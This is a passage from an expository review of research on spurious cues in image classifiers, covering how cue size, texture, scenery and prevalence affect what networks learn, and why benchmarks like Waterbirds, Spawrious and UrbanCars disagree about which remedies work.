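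Networks lose a cue more slowly than they learn it. Yang and colleagues trained networks with a few marked images, deleted those images, and continued training for another 70 epochs, as long as the original training. The spurious scores stayed about the same on all three datasets. A second method, which estimates how the deleted images changed the weights and tries to reverse those changes, did no better. Gradients can explain the difference from the texture experiment. A strong cue reduces the loss as soon as it appears, but once the marked images are gone, changing the weights that detect the mark wouldn't reduce the loss on the remaining images.

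### Which training images carry the cue

The core feature is easier to recognise in some images than in others, and this affects whether a network learns a cue that appears with it. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, trained a ResNet-20 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and scored each image early in training by

difficulty = √(sum over the classes of (predicted probability − correct value)²),

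where the correct value is 1 for the image's class and 0 for the others. An image with a probability of 0.9 for the right class and 0.1 for one wrong class scores 0.14. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8 instead, it scores 1.13.

They then drew a line through the centre of 100 images of one class and trained a new network. To measure reliance on the line, they drew it on test images of a second class and counted how many the network assigned to the first. The network relied on the line heavily when it had been drawn on the 100 hardest images, but little or not at all when it had been drawn on the 100 easiest. Reliance rose more than proportionally with difficulty.

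The line marked the same number of images in both cases and always indicated the same class, so it was equally predictive. Just as a cue can suppress the core feature, the core feature probably suppresses the line on easy images. The network soon classifies these images correctly from the object, which leaves little error for the line to reduce. The error on hard images stays large for longer, and using the line is a quick way to reduce it.

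*Better than Balancing* (2023) estimated how much each training example contributes to a model's reliance on a cue. Some examples contributed far more than others, and removing the high-contributing ones made the final classifier less biased.

Such images are harder to find when the cue is already in the data, because the cue changes the difficulty scores. Fazla and Hashemi found that removing the background from Waterbirds images changed their scores considerably. A common bird in front of unusual scenery can therefore seem harder to classify than a rare bird in front of typical scenery. Mulchandani and Kim avoided this problem in their CIFAR-10 experiment by scoring the images before adding the line.

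## When coarse-grained studies mislead

Many studies of spurious cues record only the kind of cue, such as "background" or "watermark", and its correlation with the label. The objection to these coarse-grained studies runs as follows:

1. A network's reliance on a cue depends on the cue's size, complexity, colour and location, even when its predictivity stays the same.
2. A benchmark (a standard dataset for comparing models or methods) fixes those properties at one setting.
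3. A result from the benchmark may therefore hold only at that setting, whether it concerns backgrounds in general, a particular model or a remedy.

### How far the argument holds

There is good evidence that a model's reliance on a cue depends on the cue's size and complexity, but weaker evidence that it depends on colour and location. The objection to coarse-grained studies is therefore stronger for a study that ignores a watermark's size than for one that ignores its position.

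Benchmarks with planted cues fix most of the cue's properties. The watermark in ImageNet-W always has the same text, transparency and central position. Benchmarks made from photographs are less uniform. Birds in Waterbirds vary in size, for example, so its scores are averages that depend on the mix of sizes in the test set. If a network classified 90% of large birds and 40% of small ones correctly, it would score 80% on a test set with four large birds for every small one, and 50% if the proportions were reversed.

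When a study compares models, its ranking fails to transfer only if the cue's properties affect some models more than others. If a larger cue lowered every model's accuracy by ten points, the scores would change but the ranking would not. Uneven effects do occur. On Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, strong augmentation made the ResNet-50 more accurate on 84-pixel objects in the centre of random backgrounds but less accurate on those in the corner.

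A single experiment could test all four properties on both backgrounds and watermarks, but existing experiments each cover only part of this. Hermann and colleagues varied a background's area, clarity, detail and colour, but not its location, and did not repeat the series with a watermark. The experiments with patches and stamped patterns each cover one or two properties. Testing every combination of two settings per property would take 16 training sets for each kind of cue, or 32 in all. Five runs on each would mean training 160 networks, far fewer than some published comparisons of remedies have used.

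### Texture bias in ImageNet models

The best-known result that depended on the test images concerns texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make pictures whose shape and texture cues conflicted. People mostly classified the pictures by shape and networks mostly by texture. Many researchers took this as a general difference between human and machine vision.

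Wolff and Wolff noticed that style transfer covers the whole picture with the new texture, including the background, while the object's shape occupies only part of it. Style transfer also often distorts the shape. The pictures therefore confounded the type of cue with how many pixels it covered and how clear it was.

They kept the weights of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 fixed and changed only the test images. They replaced the texture outside the object with white, then shrank the object, and in another version put the object on a landscape. The table gives the shape preference they measured, which is the share of shape answers among all answers that matched either cue. The other columns are calculated from that figure and the share of images that the network classified by either cue.

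| Test images | Shape preference | Classified by shape | Classified by texture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| Object on a landscape | 55.2% | 32% | 26% | 41% |
| Object on white | 66.3% | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| Object on white, reduced to 50% | 87.7% | 50% | 7% | 43% |
| Object on white, reduced to 25% | 89.1% | 38% | 5% | 57% |

Removing the surrounding texture tripled the number of pictures that the network classified by shape. When Wolff and Wolff gradually faded the textured surroundings back in, its preference for texture rose roughly linearly. As they had predicted, shrinking the object also shifted the network towards shape, because an object's textured area shrinks faster than its outline.

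Between 50% and 25%, the last step of the table, shape preference rose slightly even though the network recognised fewer shapes. It rose only because texture recognition fell by a larger proportion. Shrinking a picture also removes fine detail, so the texture may have become unreadable as well as smaller.

White surroundings also make the outline stand out. The landscape version partly controls for this because it removed the surrounding texture without adding the plain white contrast. Shape preference still rose by 34 points, compared with 45 on white. However, a landscape adds distracting content of its own, so the 11-point difference does not measure the effect of contrast alone.

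Earlier experiments with plain surroundings had still found a texture bias. They filled a silhouette with texture, which removes the edges inside the object, such as the line between an animal's leg and its body. Wolff and Wolff think the results differ because style transfer preserves some of these edges. Excluding pictures that cut off part of the object, such as the tip of a knife, raised shape preference from 66.3% to 72.8% on white surroundings but had little effect on the original pictures.

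The same network can therefore have a shape preference of 21% or 88%, depending on the pictures, so neither number is a property of the network alone. The experiment does not establish that ImageNet networks prefer shape, because it covers a single network and a small object on white is no more typical of photographs than an object buried in texture. It also does not show how strongly networks would learn larger or smaller cues in training. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, a later paper, matched the alterations by how much information they removed, and its results pointed back towards texture.

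### Remedies and slowly learned cues

A remedy tested on one easily learned cue may fail on one that takes longer to learn. Qiu and colleagues found this with artificial functions and pictures joined together. Joshi, Xue and colleagues tested it with more realistic images in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023), for which they made two versions of a dataset called SpuCoSun.

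SpuCoSun reverses the usual roles, making the background the core feature and an object the cue. The network classifies scenery as recreational, residential, cultural or infrastructure. In 98.5% of training images, the scene contains a generated object of a matching type, such as sports equipment in a recreational scene. The sports equipment is always a golf ball in the fast version, but can be a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball in the slow version. The images are otherwise identical, and networks learned the cue sooner when it was always the same object.

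Joshi and colleagues compared ordinary training with eight remedies. Just Train Twice, SPARE and EIIL estimate which images belong to the minority groups without labels for the cue. Group balancing uses the true labels to sample equally from every group. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Fast cue | Slow cue |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 63.5% | 55.8% |
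| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Group balancing | 64.4% | 69.9% |

The slow cue did less damage under ordinary training but was harder for two of the three guessing methods to correct. Joshi and colleagues found that these methods put more minority images in the majority groups when the cue was slow. This supports Qiu and colleagues' explanation that an early model learns the core feature alongside a slow cue.

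All three methods still did far better than ordinary training when the cue was slow, and EIIL's score hardly changed. But the slow cue did change how SPARE compared with group balancing. SPARE did slightly better with the fast cue, which would suggest that cue labels are unnecessary, but almost eight points worse with the slow one.

The two versions also differ in ways other than complexity. The three kinds of ball vary in colour and probably in size, and each appears less often than the golf ball does when it is the only kind. The experiment therefore shows that a more varied cue changes the result, but it doesn't isolate which aspect of the variety matters.

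Studies may also disagree because they tuned their models differently. Joshi and colleagues trained over 5,000 models and found that a poor choice of training settings could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70 points. When they tuned ordinary training, it reached 80.1% on Waterbirds, compared with the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained with default settings.

### The same kind of cue with different scenery

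Two sets of backgrounds with the same correlation can give very different results. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) generated 152,064 images of four dog breeds against six backgrounds (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow) and arranged them into easy, medium and hard sets.

Three of the sets use many-to-many correlations, in which a pair of breeds shares a pair of backgrounds. In the easy set, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on dirt and in jungle, while labradors and corgis appear on snow and on beaches. The test images swap the two pairs of backgrounds. The medium set has the same structure, but bulldogs and dachshunds appear in deserts and on mountains, and labradors and corgis on dirt and in jungle. The same coarse description would fit both sets: four breeds, a background cue and a perfect correlation between breed pairs and background pairs.

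These accuracies are for an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the swapped test images. IRM and CausIRL are remedies that favour features whose relation to the label is stable across different parts of the training data.

| Training method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |
| IRM | 76.2% | 67.8% | 60.9% |
| CausIRL | 85.8% | 63.2% | 68.9% |

Changing the scenery lowered the accuracy of ordinary training by 31 points. It also reordered the six methods that Lynch and colleagues tested. IRM was the worst on the easy set and the best on the medium one, while ordinary training fell from second place to last. A researcher who used only one of these sets would either conclude that IRM does harm or recommend it, depending on the set.

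The results do not show which property of the scenery made some sets harder than others. Lynch and colleagues chose the sets by testing a standard classifier on different combinations, and they give no theoretical reason for the differences. Colour, detail and the similarity of two backgrounds could each play a part. The order of difficulty also depends on the network. A ResNet-18 with ordinary training scored lower on the hard set than on the medium one (47.0% against 51.4%), but the ResNet-50 scored lower on the medium set.

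### Two cues in one picture

A benchmark with a single cue also cannot show what happens to other cues when a remedy suppresses that one. The task in Li and colleagues' UrbanCars dataset is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The car stands in the centre of a street or country scene, with a second object on the right, such as a fireplug or a cow. The scene and the second object each match the car's type in 95% of training images, independently of each other, so both match in 90.25% of the images and neither matches in 0.25%.

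Li and colleagues measured how many percentage points accuracy fell when one or both cues did not match. They compared ordinary training with several remedies, including Sagawa and colleagues' GroupDRO, which gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. GroupDRO needs cue labels to define the groups.

| Method and cue labels used | Background does not match | Object does not match | Neither matches |
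|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO, both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With ordinary training, the drop in accuracy when both cues failed was far larger than the two separate drops combined. When only one cue failed, the other still supported the right answer. A study of the background alone would therefore find a drop of about 15 points and could greatly underestimate how much the network depended on cues.

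GroupDRO weakened the cue that its group labels covered but strengthened the other cue. With background labels, it reduced the loss from the background but more than doubled the loss from the object. Object labels had the opposite effect.

The timing of a remedy can determine which cue it suppresses. After one pass through the data, 82.6% of an ordinary network's predictions matched the background and 60.6% matched the object. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When Just Train Twice used a first model trained for one pass, the accuracy loss from the background fell to 8.1 points and the loss from the object rose to 13.3. With a first model trained for two passes, the losses were 23.3 and 5.3 points. In a benchmark with only one of these cues, one extra pass could change whether the method appears useful or harmful.

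Li and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet, but most of the increases there are small. For example, training on pictures with altered textures raised the watermark's benefit to carton images from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three of the 50 validation images. UrbanCars provides stronger evidence, although its cues have fixed positions and Li and colleagues did not vary their size. The network may have learned the background first because it covers more of the picture, but the experiment does not test this.

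Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each known kind of cue and combines them according to the image. It reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It needs no cue labels for individual images, but someone must know in advance which kinds of cue to expect.

### Why benchmarks disagree

If results depend on the cue, different benchmarks should favour different remedies. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published worst-group accuracies and found this pattern. Results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and negatively correlated with those on NICO++, a set of objects photographed in different contexts. Deep Feature Reweighting was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

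To explain the disagreement, Bell and colleagues proposed a measure of how much a spurious correlation adds to the difficulty of a task. They train one model in the ordinary way and another that gives each image a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. Then

*K* = log (probability of the correct labels under the reweighted model ÷ their probability under the ordinary model),

calculated on the worst group. If the reweighted model gives the correct label of one image a probability of 0.8 and the ordinary model gives it 0.3, *K* for that image is log(0.8 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.98. A value near zero means that correcting for the cue makes little difference.

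Unlike a correlation, *K* also depends on how easily a network can use the cue and the core feature. *K* fell when Bell and colleagues added noise to the backgrounds of Waterbirds and rose when they added noise to the birds. The correlation stayed the same throughout, which supports the claim that correlation alone does not adequately describe a benchmark.

Their results also limit what we can conclude from the disagreement. *K* is 1.32 for Waterbirds but −0.47 for NICO++, so the spurious correlation is not the main difficulty in NICO++. The two benchmarks probably give different results because they test different problems, not because the same kind of cue differs in size or colour. ImageNetBG, a benchmark of ImageNet objects and backgrounds, failed more basic tests. Ordinary training did almost equally well on all its groups, and the remedies had such similar scores that good ones could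 hardly be told from bad.

Bell and colleagues also made Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds that replaces water and land with urban and rural scenes. It had the same *K*, and remedies transferred well between the two datasets. The best method for Citybirds scored within 0.3 points of the top method when used on Waterbirds, and the best method for Waterbirds scored within two points of the top method on Citybirds. Changing the scenery therefore does not always change the result, although it did in *Spawrious*.

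They recommend choosing the remedy that performs best on the benchmark with the closest *K*. This gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of eight datasets, but the gains were small. Average worst-group accuracy over the eight was 71.8% with this rule, 71.5% with the method that did best on average over all benchmarks, and 72.3% with the method that did best over only the valid benchmarks. *K* alone may not be enough to match a remedy to a dataset, since a large faint cue and a small bright one could have the same *K*.

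### Describing dataset bias in more detail

A more detailed description of a spurious cue can start with how common it is. *Towards Real World Debiasing* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the standard benchmarks are unusual because every image contains a misleading cue. Every Waterbirds picture, for example, has either water or land behind the bird. In a natural collection, a watermark may appear in only a few pictures, and its absence may indicate almost nothing about the label.

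They describe each value of a cue, such as "watermark present", by its magnitude, and the whole dataset by its prevalence:

magnitude = sum over the labels of *P*(label) × log (*P*(label) ÷ *P*(label given the cue value))

prevalence = share of images with a cue value whose magnitude exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose half the images in a two-class dataset show cartons, 2% of all images have a watermark, and 90% of the watermarked images show cartons. The magnitude for "watermark present" is 0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.51, so the cue is strong where it occurs. The magnitude for "watermark absent" is about 0.0001. With a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence is only 2%.

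The benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined had a prevalence of 100% at that threshold. Prevalence was 8% for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of web photographs, and 15% for race and predicted reoffending in COMPAS, a table of court records. Two datasets, one of which has no images, are a narrow basis for a general claim about real data.

Whether a remedy helps can depend on how common the cue is. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model and gives more weight to the images on which this model does poorly. Wang and colleagues tested it on coloured digits, measuring accuracy on images whose colour conflicted with the label. With a strong cue, the method raised this accuracy from 48.5% to 65.6% when the cue was in every image, but lowered it from 85.2% to 58.0% when the cue was rare. In the rare case, the biased model learns the digits themselves from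 the many images without a misleading colour, so the method gives those images too little weight.

They largely corrected this by scrambling the shapes in the biased model's images, so that it could learn little except the cue. This raised accuracy on the rare cue to 90.6%. The fix requires knowing that shape is the core feature and that the cue survives scrambling.

Magnitude and prevalence both describe how the cue and label occur together. They leave out the watermark's size, solidity, colour and location. A full description would need these too, because two datasets could match on both statistics but differ in the cue's availability.

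More detail helps only if it concerns the cause of the problem. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the groups that bias mitigation methods use. In one of its four datasets, networks had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. The spurious cue, a pacemaker, matched the diagnosis in 95% of images for one sex and 80% for the other. A network that relied on pacemakers could therefore be less accurate for one sex, even though sex was not the cue.

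Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models across the four datasets. Grouping images by cue and label improved results on unbiased test data, in some cases by more than 0.10 in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Grouping by the other attribute, which was sex in the X-rays, gave worse results than no remedy in 10 of 16 experiments. Splitting groups at random into smaller ones had no significant effect, and nor did using more specific real categories in a dataset of online comments, such as mentions of Christianity instead of any religion.

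They attribute this to how closely reweighting the groups can bring the training data to an unbiased mixture. In their data, the distance to that mixture was initially 0.527. Weighting by sex, or its equivalent, did not change it. Weighting by cue and label reduced it to 0.113, and weighting by cue, label and the other attribute reduced it to zero. The same reasoning applies to cue properties, so recording the colour of every watermark would not help if networks respond to size.

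### The case for coarse-grained studies

Coarse-grained studies can find cues that researchers would not think to plant. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (NeurIPS 2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues gave the vision-language model GPT-4o 55,911 questions about images from existing question sets, and it answered 11,225 wrongly. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 of these mistakes that a spurious cue might explain, and human reviewers accepted 194 of them.

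For each of these, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected cue and ten without it. They kept a case only if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the cue. This left 124 cues, such as an umbrella on a sunny day, which leads a model to answer that it is raining. In 37.1% of cases, the model seemed to follow the most visually dominant object in the scene, and in 33.1% it was misled by objects that usually appear together.

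Fifteen models from 2025 or earlier answered the 124 original questions. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was right on 35.0%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 68% and 85%. GPT-4o scored 17.3% on the original questions, partly because the researchers had selected questions it had answered wrongly. The other models' low scores are more informative because they suggest that different models make many of the same errors.

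A natural-image study can find cues, such as the umbrella, that no experiment with coloured circles would have found. It also measures the harm directly. If a hospital wants to know whether its classifier fails when a pacemaker is present, it needs to test real pacemakers at their usual size and position, not ones twice as large. The objection to coarse-grained studies applies to such a result only if someone extends the result to other cues.

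Effects measured in artificial images may also fail to transfer to photographs. In photographs, size, detail and predictivity often change together, and a property that has a clear effect in a drawing may have a negligible one beside the others. The circles and the enlarged birds of Hermann and colleagues gave similar results, which is some evidence that the effect of size transfers. There is less evidence for colour and location.

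A coarse-grained study can't explain the failures it finds. The label "visually dominant" suggests that size matters, but the benchmark's categories were assigned with the help of another language model and the objects were not measured, so a dominant object could be large, bright, central or all three.

Results on the same benchmark suggest that one remedy could work for several cues. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images for some of the cues and tested it on the benchmark's original questions for others. Accuracy on those questions rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. The researchers suggest that the model learned to look at the whole scene, but it may partly have learned to avoid whichever answer seems most obvious, which would help on the benchmark and hurt on ordinary questions. Mixing ordinary questions into the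 training set raised accuracy on ordinary questions to 74.5% but lowered it on the benchmark to 64.8%.

Studies of natural images could partly answer the objection, without new training runs, by measuring the cues already in the images. Fatima and colleagues did this for the size and position of ImageNet objects. For the carton watermarks, researchers could record the area, opacity, colour and position in each training image. These measurements would show which settings the result covers and give later experiments realistic values to test, though they would not separate the effects of properties that vary together.
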